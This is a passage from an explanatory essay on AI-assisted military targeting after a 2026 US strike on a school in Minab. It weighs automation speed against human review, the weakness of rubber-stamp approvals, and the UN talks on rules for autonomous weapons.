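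Comparing current satellite images of the targets with older ones would probably have helped, and it would have taken fairly little work. If an analyst needs 30 minutes per target, 1,000 targets would take 500 hours, or about 63 people working one eight-hour shift. Two or three people could have done it over the month before the war. Some targeting experts want an automatic comparison with public maps, which could pick out the entries that most need analysts' attention. It is unclear whether anyone asked for a comparison of images in this case. Reviewers would also have needed the authority to take the school off the list. They presumably had that authority formally, but nothing suggests that they saw a reason to use it.

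ProPublica reports that President Trump, without evidence, told reporters on 7 March that the strike was "done by Iran". Central Command declined to discuss the strike or any role for AI with The Washington Post (2026). An official told CNN, in a report carried by Egypt Independent, that Central Command received the investigation's findings in April but wanted to look further because the failures went back years and involved several layers of possible mistakes. By July the administration had still not directly accepted blame (AP, 2026), and members of Congress were demanding the findings (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). O'Connor writes that the Pentagon had not released them by 26 November.

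A long chain of errors is a reason not to place all the blame on the last person who approved the target. But it is also why, nine months later, the families have no official account of who made which mistake.

### When speed is worth having

The military case for automation is strongest for defence against missiles. Patriot engaged all nine Iraqi missiles that threatened the areas it defended, and none caused damage or deaths among coalition forces. Despite his criticism, Hawley thinks a high degree of automation is clearly necessary when many missiles arrive at once, because operators would be overwhelmed if they checked each shot.

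Faster intelligence also protects aircrews. According to The Washington Institute, the head of US Air Force special operations credits AI with cutting the time to get intelligence to a cockpit from 20 or 30 minutes to two or three seconds. In Brehmer's terms, this shortens the information delay and leaves the decision with the pilot.

The need for speed is a weaker reason to skip human review when the target is a building. Unlike an incoming missile, a naval base will still be there in an hour, so there is time to consult someone. Commanders may need to hit many buildings at once to keep the advantage of surprise, but someone can still check the list before the strikes begin. Speed also didn't win the war. O'Connor reports that by July the head of Central Command was telling Washington that the target list was mostly exhausted, while Iran went on fighting. Feldstein thinks leaders confused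 the pace and scale of strikes with victory.

Supporters can also argue that machines make fewer mistakes than tired or frightened people. In 1988 the USS Vincennes, which had no AI aboard, shot down an airliner carrying 290 people, and investigators blamed human error by an overwhelmed crew. The published evidence on Maven favours human analysts but is old. Air Force Times cites Pentagon data, published by Bloomberg in 2024, showing that Maven correctly identified about 60 per cent of objects, and under 30 per cent in bad conditions, while human analysts identified 84 per cent. Image recognition has improved a great deal since then, so those figures are a poor guide to the system that the US used in 2026. They also measure only object identification, and an analyst or a machine can correctly identify a building without knowing that it is now a school.

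The usual answer to these worries is that a person makes the final decision. The Cipher Brief essay, whose author favours faster systems, questions whether this achieves much. If reviewers redo the machine's analysis, the machine saves little time, and if they don't, they can only approve what it proposes. An army that relies on such approvals then gets "the worst of both options", a slower system that is no safer. The essay argues that armies should either slow the system down until people can properly review its output, or admit that the machine is deciding and build the controls and accountability to match.

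That is a fair description of a reviewer who has only 20 seconds and the machine's own file. But reviewers can be useful without redoing the whole analysis. They can use evidence the machine didn't supply to test the assumption that would matter most if it were wrong. The Tornado case needed a call to someone who knew where friendly aircraft were, and Minab needed a recent photograph. The Cipher Brief is more convincing about the choice an army faces once it has decided against such checks.

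### Rules for weapons that decide

Governments have been discussing autonomous weapons at the UN for 13 years. On 21 November 2026, at a conference in Geneva, they agreed to start drafting international rules. The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (November 2026) reports that experts have two years to write a text. Governments have not decided whether it will be binding. The United States had proposed a five-year path to a nonbinding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules.

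Much will depend on how the text defines autonomous weapons. A common definition, shared by the US weapons directive, covers a weapon that, once switched on, can select and attack targets without further human intervention. Patriot, the system that killed three airmen in 2003, probably fits this definition in automatic mode, although governments may want an exception for missile defence. Lavender and Maven do not fit it, because they recommend targets and a person formally decides. A rule based on this definition would therefore cover Patriot but not Maven, which helped produce the target list that included the school in Minab.

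It would also be easy to avoid. An army could add an "approve" button to an autonomous weapon, give the operator 20 seconds and no other source of information, and call the result "decision support". Uber similarly tried to use its human reviewers to stay outside the EU's limits on automated decisions.

A wider definition could take in the software that armies use for maps, weather forecasts and fuel, all of which can affect what they attack, and a treaty that covered everything would probably attract few signatures. Negotiators could instead borrow the "draws strongly" test from the SCHUFA ruling on credit scores. For targeting, this would mean checking how often officers rejected the software's proposals and what else they had looked at before they approved one. But only the armed forces hold those records, and the Pentagon has had its investigators' findings on one strike since April and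 has not published them.
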